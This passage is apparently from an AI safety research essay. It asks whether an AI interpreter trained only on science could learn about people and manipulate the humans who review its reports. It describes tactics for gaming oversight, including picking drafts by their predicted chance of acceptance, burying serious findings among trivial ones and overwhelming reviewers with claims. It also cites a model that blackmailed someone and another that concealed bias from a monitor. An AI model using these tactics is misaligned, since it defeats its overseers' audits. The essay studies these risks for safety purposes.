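Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered arguments of this kind in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that concepts get much of their meaning from how they relate to other concepts, and that people have plenty of meaningful concepts that refer to nothing in the world. They conclude that a model's architecture, training data or objective can't show whether it has meanings, and that the only way to tell is to examine how its internal states relate to each other. An interpreter examines these relations, so if Piantadosi and Hill are right, an interpreter that mapped them fully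 would acquire much of the meaning of "fear".

Newman's objection applies here too, since a network of roles is still a structure and needs to connect with the world somewhere. A later answer is that the connection is historical. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of words from the people who used them first. Most people can talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other speakers can. The interpreter's private symbol for 812 might inherit its meaning similarly, through a chain from frightened people to their writing, then to the target model and the interpreter. But an AI can refer to fear and still know nothing about it that would be useful for manipulation. Inheriting the symbol's meaning would not help the interpreter recognise a frightened person, just as knowing the word "elm" does not help someone pick out the tree.

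### Matching two systems without a dictionary

An interpreter could connect its map with the world by matching the map to something the interpreter already understood. Several groups have matched the internal spaces of different networks without a list of which items correspond.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between the vectors that different models use to represent text. Each model gives passages with similar meanings nearby vectors, but two models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. Vec2vec learns to translate between them, typically from a million vectors per model, with each model's vectors coming from different passages. The translator is trained to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from genuine ones. Training also penalises it if a vector translated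 there and back doesn't return to its starting point, or if passages that were close together end up far apart.

To test the method, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest genuine vector belonged to the same passage. They used 800 candidates for the tweets and 8,192 for the other tests.

| Models | Test passages | Correct matches, worst to best pair |
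|---|---|---|
| Text only | Questions and encyclopaedia answers | 82% to 100% |
| Text only | Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Text only | Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| Text to CLIP, which also learned from images | Questions and encyclopaedia answers | 0% to 35% |
| CLIP to text | Questions and encyclopaedia answers | 0% to 72% |

The perfect scores on medical records came from two models with the same base architecture, whose vectors were already similar enough to match encyclopaedia passages without translation. For models with different base architectures, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so the high scores in the top row are impressive. For some pairs of models, text reconstructed from the translated vectors also revealed information about up to 80 per cent of a small sample of corporate emails.

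Vec2vec needs a lot of data. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy in one test fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. More importantly for the interpreter, both models in every pair had learned from human data, and the researchers could run one of them on any text they liked. They could interpret an unknown vector by matching it to a familiar one because they already knew what the familiar one meant.

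*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) tests whether pictures can be matched with words by comparing distances within a vision model and a language model. For each category, such as cats, the researchers averaged the vectors of many images in the vision model and of many descriptions in the language model. They then looked for the pairing of image and text categories that made the distances in the two models agree best. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane" in one model, it should be in the other too. Ten categories allow 10! = 3,628,800 pairings. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, the researchers found meaningful matches for many sets of categories. But success varied widely with the choice of categories, and part of their method searches for sets that are likely to match.

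The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, inspired both methods. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. If this were fully true, a language model's representation of the world might resemble the one an interpreter had already learned from physics.

Later evidence has weakened the case for the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues tested it on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, and measured the overlap. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test but searched for neighbours in larger collections. The overlap was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pairs and 0.8 per cent with 15 million, although models of the same kind continued to have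 similar neighbours. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

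Other papers have tried to establish what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the scores by comparing them with scores for shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the links that join a whole collection with the least total length also tend to be the same across models, but the lengths of those links match much less. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best-matching layers can itself make overall convergence disappear, and so treats the question of whether models converge overall as open.

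Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true, it would help the interpreter only with subjects both systems had learned about. *Domain-specific language alignment of multimodal embeddings towards explainable predictions* (2026) notes that content missing from either space limits how well the two can align. A science-only AI could match its representations of chemistry with the target model's, but it would have no representations of fear to match.

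### Chemistry as a bilingual key

Shared scientific knowledge could still give the interpreter a starting point. According to the *anchor argument*, an interpreter could identify the parts of a language model that deal with science and use them to decode the rest, much as a scholar uses a bilingual inscription to decipher an unknown language. The argument rests on reasoning rather than an experimental result, though experiments provide evidence about some of its steps.

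The interpreter knows the counting numbers, the units of measurement and the periodic table, and language models represent these too. The 118 elements have a fixed order, and similar chemical behaviour recurs at intervals. Few other sets of features would fit this pattern, so the interpreter could probably work out which feature stands for carbon. If its training included scientific papers in English, it could skip this step because it would already know thousands of English words.

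The interpreter could then decode the words around the anchors. If it has identified the words for water, ethanol, the numbers and degrees Celsius, it might find that one unknown word often links water with 100 and ethanol with 78, and another links water with 0 and ethanol with −114. It knows the boiling and melting points of both liquids, so it can translate "boils" and "melts". It can then use each new word as an anchor for decoding others.

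From there, the interpreter could use biochemistry to start learning about people. It might know adrenaline as a molecule that makes the heart beat faster. In the target model, 812 would be linked to adrenaline, a racing pulse, sweat and things that cause injury. The interpreter could infer that 812 is a state that some large animals enter when threatened.

The interpreter can also describe compliance in physical terms. In many dialogues, one speaker mentions a situation that does not yet exist, such as a bag on the floor, and the listener soon brings it about by putting the bag there. If 3,047 is active whenever something like this happens, the interpreter has a fair definition of doing what someone says. It can then say that these animals, when threatened, tend to bring about whatever another of them specifies. The animals probably exist, because something physical must have produced the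 text and the computer that the interpreter runs on, and they are the obvious candidates.

Experiments on translation give some idea of how far decoding can spread from known words. A standard method starts with pairs of word vectors (aᵢ, bᵢ) whose meanings match, finds the rotation W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

and applies it to words outside the list. *Edeflip* (2025) cites results from 2017 in which the nearest word was a correct translation 77.4 per cent of the time between English and Spanish, 68.4 per cent between English and German, and 40.6 per cent between English and Chinese. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which used only 167 known Korean–English pairs, accuracy on other words was generally low.

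These results support the early steps of the argument better than the later ones. Speakers of all these languages live human lives and have a word for fear, yet accuracy fell as the languages became less alike. A rotation also can't supply a concept that one side lacks. The interpreter would have to build the concept of fear from its connections, as physicists built the concept of the electron from its effects. Li and colleagues' explainer failed at something similar with its invented world, but a capable scientific AI could run experiments.

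Scholars who deciphered ancient scripts faced a similar task. Jean-François Champollion worked out Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s using the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek, and his knowledge of Coptic, a later form of Egyptian. Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and Greece, had no bilingual text. Alice Kober and Michael Ventris studied how its signs varied, and Ventris could group signs that seemed to share a consonant or a vowel before he knew any of their sounds. When he guessed that certain words were Cretan place names, he could work out the sounds of many other signs, and the language turned out to be Greek. Guessing the place names was much like learning which dots are A and B in Newman's ring.

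The Maya script is a closer parallel to the interpreter's situation, and a less encouraging one, because understanding its numbers did not enable scholars to read the rest. They understood the numbers and much of the calendar by about 1900, but could not read most of what the script recorded about rulers and wars until the second half of the twentieth century. They made progress by recognising that many signs stood for sounds and by drawing on Mayan languages that people still speak. Similarly, scholars can read the numerals in Linear A, an older Cretan script, and follow some of the sums, but its language remains unknown.

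An AI interpreter would have far more material than scholars of Linear A had. Linear A survives mainly in short inscriptions, whereas a language model condenses a huge amount of writing and responds to any input the interpreter tries. But the scholars were people, so they already knew about taxes, gods and quarrels when they began studying the inscriptions.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

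A very capable interpreter might need fewer anchors than human scholars did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI, made a case for this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). A human race of geniuses sees the stars flash in a series of patterns, or frames, with long gaps between them. People work out a surprising amount from the first few frames and eventually realise that their world is a simulation in a larger universe, run by beings who think extremely slowly by comparison. They learn enough about these beings to trick one into mixing some vials, which gives the humans power in the outside world. Yudkowsky also claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

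The blogger titotal disputed the apple example in 2023. A few frames of a falling apple are compatible with a vast number of theories, and nothing in them favours general relativity over simpler ones. A rough calculation supports this. For a fall of one metre, relativistic corrections to Newton's account are of the order of

gh/c² = (9.8 × 1)/(3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶,

far too small for any webcam to register. Intelligence can't extract information that the data do not contain, which is also what the data-processing inequality implies. Yudkowsky's claim is strictly only that the theory would be under consideration, but a manipulator needs to know which of its theories about people is right.

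The interpreter has far more data than three frames, so titotal's objection is weaker here. It still needs evidence that favours one hypothesis over its rivals, and one rival to "frightened people comply" is "writers enjoy scenes in which frightened people comply". Either fiction or reports of real events could produce the link between 812 and 3,047. To tell which did, the interpreter would need some sign of which passages describe real events.

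The interpreter could not label statements about people as true or false, but its scientific knowledge might help. It could label many statements about chemistry, train a truth probe like Laubrock's on them, and then apply the probe to statements about people. It is uncertain whether the probe would work on those statements, since Laubrock's probes for human writing did not carry over from newspaper articles to chat messages.

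### Finding a belief in the internals

Even if the interpreter decodes both features correctly, it still has to show that the model treats "frightened people comply" as true, rather than as something that ought to happen or that a kidnapper hopes for. Chalmers calls the project of identifying what a system believes, wants or supposes *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of these attitudes that includes how confident the system is in each belief.

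Theories of mental content offer two main principles for deciding what an internal state represents. Under the *information* principle, a state represents fear if it reliably occurs when fear is present. Under the *use* principle, it represents fear if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at fear. Researchers rely on the information principle when they check which texts activate a feature, and on the use principle when they amplify a feature and see what changes. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

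The information principle also requires *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of whether a thing is present. A science-only interpreter would have ground truth for chemistry but not for fear. For the features that matter most to the safety case, it would therefore have to rely almost entirely on use and on what it could infer through anchors.

The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974. An interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's interpreter also knows about persons in general, which a science-only AI would not. The AI might use a general theory of agents instead. Chalmers thinks that part of what it is to have beliefs and desires is, plausibly, to act in ways one believes will bring about what one desires. An AI could learn this principle from game theory or control engineering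 without knowing anything about people, and use it to distinguish the aims of characters in a dialogue from their beliefs.

Another difficulty is that content may depend on a system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that seems just like water but differs in chemical composition. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean that liquid, even if nothing inside their heads distinguishes them from people on Earth. If the content of a model's states depends on its environment in the same way, an interpreter can't tell what those states are about from the model's internals alone. Chalmers replies that interpreters can use facts about the environment where they have them, and can otherwise often settle for *narrow content*, which depends only on the system itself. For example, they can replace "water" with a description such as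 "the clear liquid around here".

The interpreter could also refer to fear by a description, such as "the state that makes the pulse race in the creatures that wrote this text, and that often comes before compliance". If the creatures exist and the description is accurate, it refers to fear even though the interpreter has never encountered a person. The description would be almost as useful as the word "fear" for predicting what people do, so the interpreter's lack of direct contact with people is weak protection once the decoding has succeeded.

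An interpreter might not need to decode the features to use them on its operators. If they write to it in a language that the target model learned, their messages contain the same tokens that activate features 812 and 3,047 in the target. Unless someone had scrambled the target's tokens beforehand, the interpreter could look for replies that make an agreeable answer more likely without knowing what any of the words refer to. The octopus could pose as an islander in this way because it shared a cable with the people it had studied. An interpreter that exchanged only equations and test results with its operators would find it much harder to apply what it had learned.

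## Learning about people compared with having a model of them to consult

An interpreter that can still run the target model may not need to understand anything in it. This affects the other half of premise 3, that the knowledge the interpreter receives is usable. An interpreter can have access to knowledge of people in three ways. *Learned* knowledge is stored in the interpreter's own weights through training. *Noted* knowledge is in text or numbers that the interpreter keeps and reads as input, such as a file on each operator. *Consulted* knowledge stays in the target model, which the interpreter runs whenever it needs an answer.

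### Choosing between drafts

Suppose a human reviewer has to accept an interpreter's report before the work can continue. An interpreter that learned about people in training might admit a weakness in its first draft, because it knows that people trust authors who do. If it can also consult records about the reviewer, it might look up past decisions and find that this reviewer rejects anything over ten pages.

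An interpreter with neither could write 20 drafts that present the same findings in different words. It gives each draft to the target model, adds "The reviewer decided to", and records the probability that the next word is "accept". It submits the draft with the highest probability and deletes everything else.

This interpreter doesn't know what a reviewer is and retains nothing afterwards. It only needs to know which word signals success, and its instructions might include that. Giving it no memory between tasks would not prevent this.

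The gain depends on how well the target model's probabilities match the reviewer's reactions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects on the reviewer, and ρ the correlation between those effects and the target model's scores. If both are normally distributed, the draft with the highest of n scores beats the average draft by an expected

gain = ρ σ mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 drafts, mₙ is about 1.87. Even if ρ is only 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 1.87 × σ = 0.56σ, and a draft that good is better than about 71 per cent of drafts. With 1,000 drafts, mₙ is 3.24 and the figure rises to 83 per cent. A rather poor predictor of people is therefore worth consulting if drafts are cheap.

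Something close to this has already worked on real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after. In some conditions, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a separate *reward model* picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, move opinions by about 9 percentage points instead of 6, without any change to its own weights. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

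The interpreter would be in a weaker position for two reasons. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion, whereas an ordinary target model is trained only to predict text. Llama had also already learned a lot about people, so its candidate replies were sensible. If none of an interpreter's drafts would appeal to a reviewer, choosing between them would help little.

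### Language models as stand-ins for people

The usefulness of consulting a language model depends on how accurately it predicts people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made the best-known early attempt to simulate particular individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then put a person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The simulations matched 68.85 per cent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched 81.25 per cent of their own earlier answers, so Park and colleagues reported a normalised accuracy of

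68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

Simulations given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. A later summary of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83 per cent for simulations based on interviews and 74 per cent for those based on demographics.

The transcripts are noted knowledge, but they were useful because the model reading them had already learned about people. In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1,052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park says the simulations also rely on the psychological and social expertise embedded in the language model. A science-only interpreter could probably do very little with a transcript by itself, but it could pass the transcript to the target model, as Park and colleagues did, and ask how the person would probably answer.

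Later tests found much less knowledge of individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations of people who had already answered more than 500 questions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the simulations predicted which people would give higher answers to a question than others.

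| What the model received about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues found that hundreds of answers about someone's personality, reasoning and preferences barely improved the accuracy of simulations of that person. The simulations also stereotyped people and portrayed them as too rational.

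Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well without capturing anyone in particular. They divide each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + stable personal difference + noise.

A model that gives everyone the average answer will have a small error whenever people differ little. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average beat the language model. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, which made it possible to separate stable differences between them from noise. No predictor can explain noise, so the most any could explain was the 61.2 per cent of variation around the average that came from stable differences. The language model's predictions explained 5.28 per cent of the variation, or about 9 per cent of that maximum.

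Training models to learn from human answers did not solve this. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data from 210 experiments, and the models then predicted responses in unseen studies more accurately. But when Ahn and colleagues tested a model trained on 170 of those experiments, it still predicted less accurately than the average answer did. Two other models became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ on a particular question after such training.

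These failures are less reassuring than they look, because someone can use the average answer as a prediction only if they have already asked people the question. The language models had not seen the answers, yet in one dataset their average predictions correlated at 0.77 with people's real averages. An interpreter choosing between drafts also needs to know how a change of wording changes the response, which social scientists call a *treatment effect*. The average effect is enough if the reviewer reacts much as other people do.

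Language models predict average effects fairly well. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they exaggerated the size of the effects. Vivalt, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), gave newer models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

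A model can produce realistic answers and still predict effects inaccurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that choosing prompts that gave realistic individual answers made the predicted effects less accurate. An interpreter would therefore do better to check the target model against real reactions, such as a record of which reports reviewers accepted. None of these studies asked models to predict how an expert reacts to different wordings of a technical report, so ρ for the reviewer is unknown.

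### Models trained without a hazardous subject

The main way to stop a model from learning about a subject is to keep that subject out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. A looser filter sent flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

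The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing subject, they scored at about chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not give them the knowledge either. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training, is not much in absolute terms. They expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. An interpreter would not face this obstacle, because a language model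 can write as much text about people as anyone asks for.

The filtered models could still use the knowledge they lacked when it was supplied in the prompt. In an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions along with the abstracts that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. *UnUnlearning* (2024) had already argued that removing knowledge from a model is not enough if someone can put it back through the prompt. *Circuit breaking*, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful material, prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts. No defence withstood an attack that combined further training with access to the abstracts.

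Some of this applies to knowledge of people. A science-only AI's ignorance of people would probably be harder to undo than that of an ordinary language model trained to forget about them. The science-only AI might also learn less from text it is given than the filtered models did. Those models knew English and general biology, so they could follow an abstract about viruses, but a science-only AI might need to consult the target model to follow a page about jealousy.

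Filtering training data would work less well for information about people than for dangerous biology. A word like "pathogen" helps to identify the small share of documents that discuss dangerous biology. No blocklist could isolate the documents that reveal something about people, because almost anything a person writes shows how people argue, complain or try to impress each other. Even a physics paper is partly an attempt to convince reviewers. Developers could instead include only selected material, such as formal proofs and instrument readings, but the AI would then miss much of the scientific literature.

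O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity, against which other researchers' filtering has protected less reliably. Knowledge of how people react is spread as widely as those tendencies, though it is not itself a tendency. Ignorance of people might also wear off faster than ignorance of virology, since nearly any sample of human writing would help an AI learn what it had missed.

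### Knowing about persuasion and being able to persuade

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a game where a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the listener knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well.

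o3 was better than human persuaders at persuading human listeners, though the difference was significant only when the persuaders could see the listener's knowledge and preferences. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without explicit reasoning about the other person's mind, for example through rhetoric. An interpreter might therefore be able to persuade its operators even if it failed a test of working out what they think.

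The most detailed account of what makes a model persuasive comes from trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues.

| What changed | Effect on opinions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.50 |
| A reward model choosing replies for open models | +2.32 |
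| A reward model choosing replies for developers' own models | +0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |

Personalisation never added more than 1 point, even when the reward model had people's initial views, demographics and politics. Prompts based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

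Other studies of personalisation have found different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results may differ because researchers use different kinds of personal information, and that personality or moral values may help more than demographics.

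Newer experiments support the importance of facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

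Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would not reassure operators much, because a reviewer only has to stay persuaded until the report is approved.

Accepting a report is also an action, and facts seem to matter less for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 points. The prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Psychological technique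 helped, but facts alone achieved about two-thirds of the best result.

Taken together, the trials suggest that a lack of psychological knowledge isn't what limits how persuasive a language model is. They can't show that a persuader could do without such knowledge altogether, because every model tested had learned from human writing. Even a persuader that relies on facts has to know which facts people will find relevant, which is knowledge about people. A science-only AI might be unable to argue for a change in housing policy because it doesn't know why people care about rent.

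A technical report is different because the relevant facts are about weights, activations and test results, which a science-only interpreter would know better than its reviewer. It could fill a report with more claims than anyone has time to check, without consulting the target model or knowing anything about psychology. Participants in the 2026 debating experiments were poor at noticing false claims, but they were members of the public discussing politics. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so an expert reviewer with time to check the claims would presumably be harder to persuade.

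## Which reasons for keeping the AI ignorant still hold

According to premise 4, the ignorance safety case requires the AI to lack knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant had several reasons for withholding that knowledge, and a leak would undermine some of them much more than others. The damage also depends greatly on what leaks. The interpreter might learn only *structure*, such as that feature 812 tends to precede feature 3,047. It might learn *general psychology*, such as that a certain kind of creature complies when threatened, without connecting this to anyone it deals with. Or it might gain *usable knowledge* of real people, including whoever reviews its reports.

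An interpreter will probably soon learn more than general psychology. If it receives verdicts on its reports, it has evidence that something reads them, and the obvious candidates are the creatures that wrote the target model's training text. Knowledge of structure can also be enough to influence people if the interpreter can run the target model on its drafts, so the table assumes that it can't. A reason "holds" if the interpreter is still ignorant enough for its operators to get the intended benefit.

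| Benefit of ignorance | Structure only | General psychology | Usable knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm from a reversed goal | Holds | Holds | Mostly holds |
| Nothing for outsiders to threaten | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No mind crime or unexpected agents | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Independent audits | Holds | Weakened | Fails |
| Less ability to manipulate | Mostly holds | Weakened | Fails |
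| Easier oversight of the AI's thinking | Weakened | Fails | Fails |

### Goals, threats and simulated people

OpenAI once accidentally reversed a goal while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Raters were told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

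The result was so bad because the reward encoded human judgements. Reversing the reward of an interpreter that was learning to predict activations would produce useless explanations. Leakage doesn't change this much, because knowing what people value doesn't put their values into the interpreter's objective. Leakage would matter more if the operators also rewarded the interpreter for its reviewers' approval. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who commented on the 2019 essay, doubted that this kind of error was a serious danger. He thought the danger required a general-purpose optimiser with a fixed formula for human preferences that nobody could later correct, and he didn't expect anyone to build AI that way.

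Threats from outsiders work only against an AI that cares about something they can harm. Threatening to harm people wouldn't sway an interpreter that is indifferent to them, however much psychology it knows. Shah thought the risk of threats was a poor reason for keeping an AI ignorant anyway. He would much rather have an AI that is open to threats because it shares people's values than one that is immune because it doesn't.

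The worries about mind crime and unexpected agents depend on what the AI computes, whether or not it understands the computation. An interpreter runs the target model repeatedly in its experiments, so if the characters the model simulates have any moral status, the interpreter creates more of them. It might also copy the target's procedure for predicting a scheming character, which could include a search for good schemes, even if the interpreter knows the character only as a cluster of numbers. Learning the model's structure alone is therefore enough to weaken both reasons for keeping the AI ignorant. Shah agreed with Kumar and Garrabrant, though, that unexpected agents add little risk.

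### Audits and manipulation

Reviewers' approval is good evidence only if bad reports seldom get past them. The interpreter can't learn from structure which flaws a reviewer will miss, so knowing structure doesn't help it get more bad reports approved. General psychology can start to help it do so once it suspects that its reader is one of the creatures it has learned about. With usable knowledge, it can tailor its reports to the reader directly, and the audit is no longer independent.

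Shah thought this mattered much less than getting the training method right. He also argued that an AI whose work suits people's preferences must already have some information about those preferences, so no audit is fully independent. That objection is fair for a transit system, which has to suit its passengers. It is weaker against an account of a neural network, because the network is the same whatever people want and reviewers can test parts of the account by running the network.

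Shah did accept that ignorance makes manipulation harder. The protection was never complete, since an interpreter that knew no psychology could still overwhelm a reviewer with technical claims. Leakage adds the ability to work out what a particular person wants or fears, which the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed to blackmail Kyle.

One reader of the 2019 essay objected to its claim that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. The reader imagined a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. A criminal might find the predictions useful, but nobody would say the model was close to committing the perfect crime. Garrabrant later explained that he was concerned less with a system drifting from modelling into manipulation than with whether an overseer could tell the two apart.

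### Telling manipulation from honest work

Garrabrant gave this explanation in a conversation with Shah, published in 2021, where he said that the 2019 essay had left out his strongest reason. He thought a detailed boundary between good and bad behaviour would be very hard to draw, but overseers could manage with a cruder one if it excluded all the bad behaviour and allowed enough good behaviour to be useful. An AI that thinks about transistors and scanners and never about people might stay within such a boundary. He guessed that with perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers could learn to distinguish an AI's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models its overseers for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them.

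Suppose an interpreter predicts that its reviewer will misread a table. It could use the prediction to redraw the table or to hide an error there, so finding the prediction inside the system doesn't show whether the system is honest. In an AI that works on semiconductors, the same prediction would be out of place, so finding it would be a warning.

Interpretability researchers have run into a version of this problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires clear examples of deception and honesty, and that whether an example counts as deceptive depends on what the system believes and is trying to do. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. In one of their AI examples, a model summarises loan applications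 for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might be planning to conceal what it is doing, or it might have picked up a habit of phrasing, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

Researchers have nevertheless turned probes into working safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, and the best results on detecting lies are strong. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, and it was impossible to tell which from the text. A probe applied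 to the models' activations caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

Garrabrant therefore looks too pessimistic about outright lies. But Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately don't try to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. An interpreter could do a lot of damage with such statements, for example by burying one serious finding among 30 trivial ones.

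False alarms are another difficulty. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification that ranks a deceptive case above an honest one about 98 per cent of the time. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of deceptive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. If the 2 per cent setting performed equally well on 100,000 reports, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch about 57 of the deceptive reports and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms.

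### When people are the subject of the work

The crude boundary suits an AI that works on physics, but an AI that interprets a language model is partly studying people. To find out whether the model flatters its users, the interpreter has to represent something like "this user is upset, and agreeing would calm them" as a description of what the model computes. An alarm for thoughts about people would go off constantly. The overseers could stop the work, or allow such thoughts and try to pick out the manipulative ones, which Garrabrant thought was hopeless.

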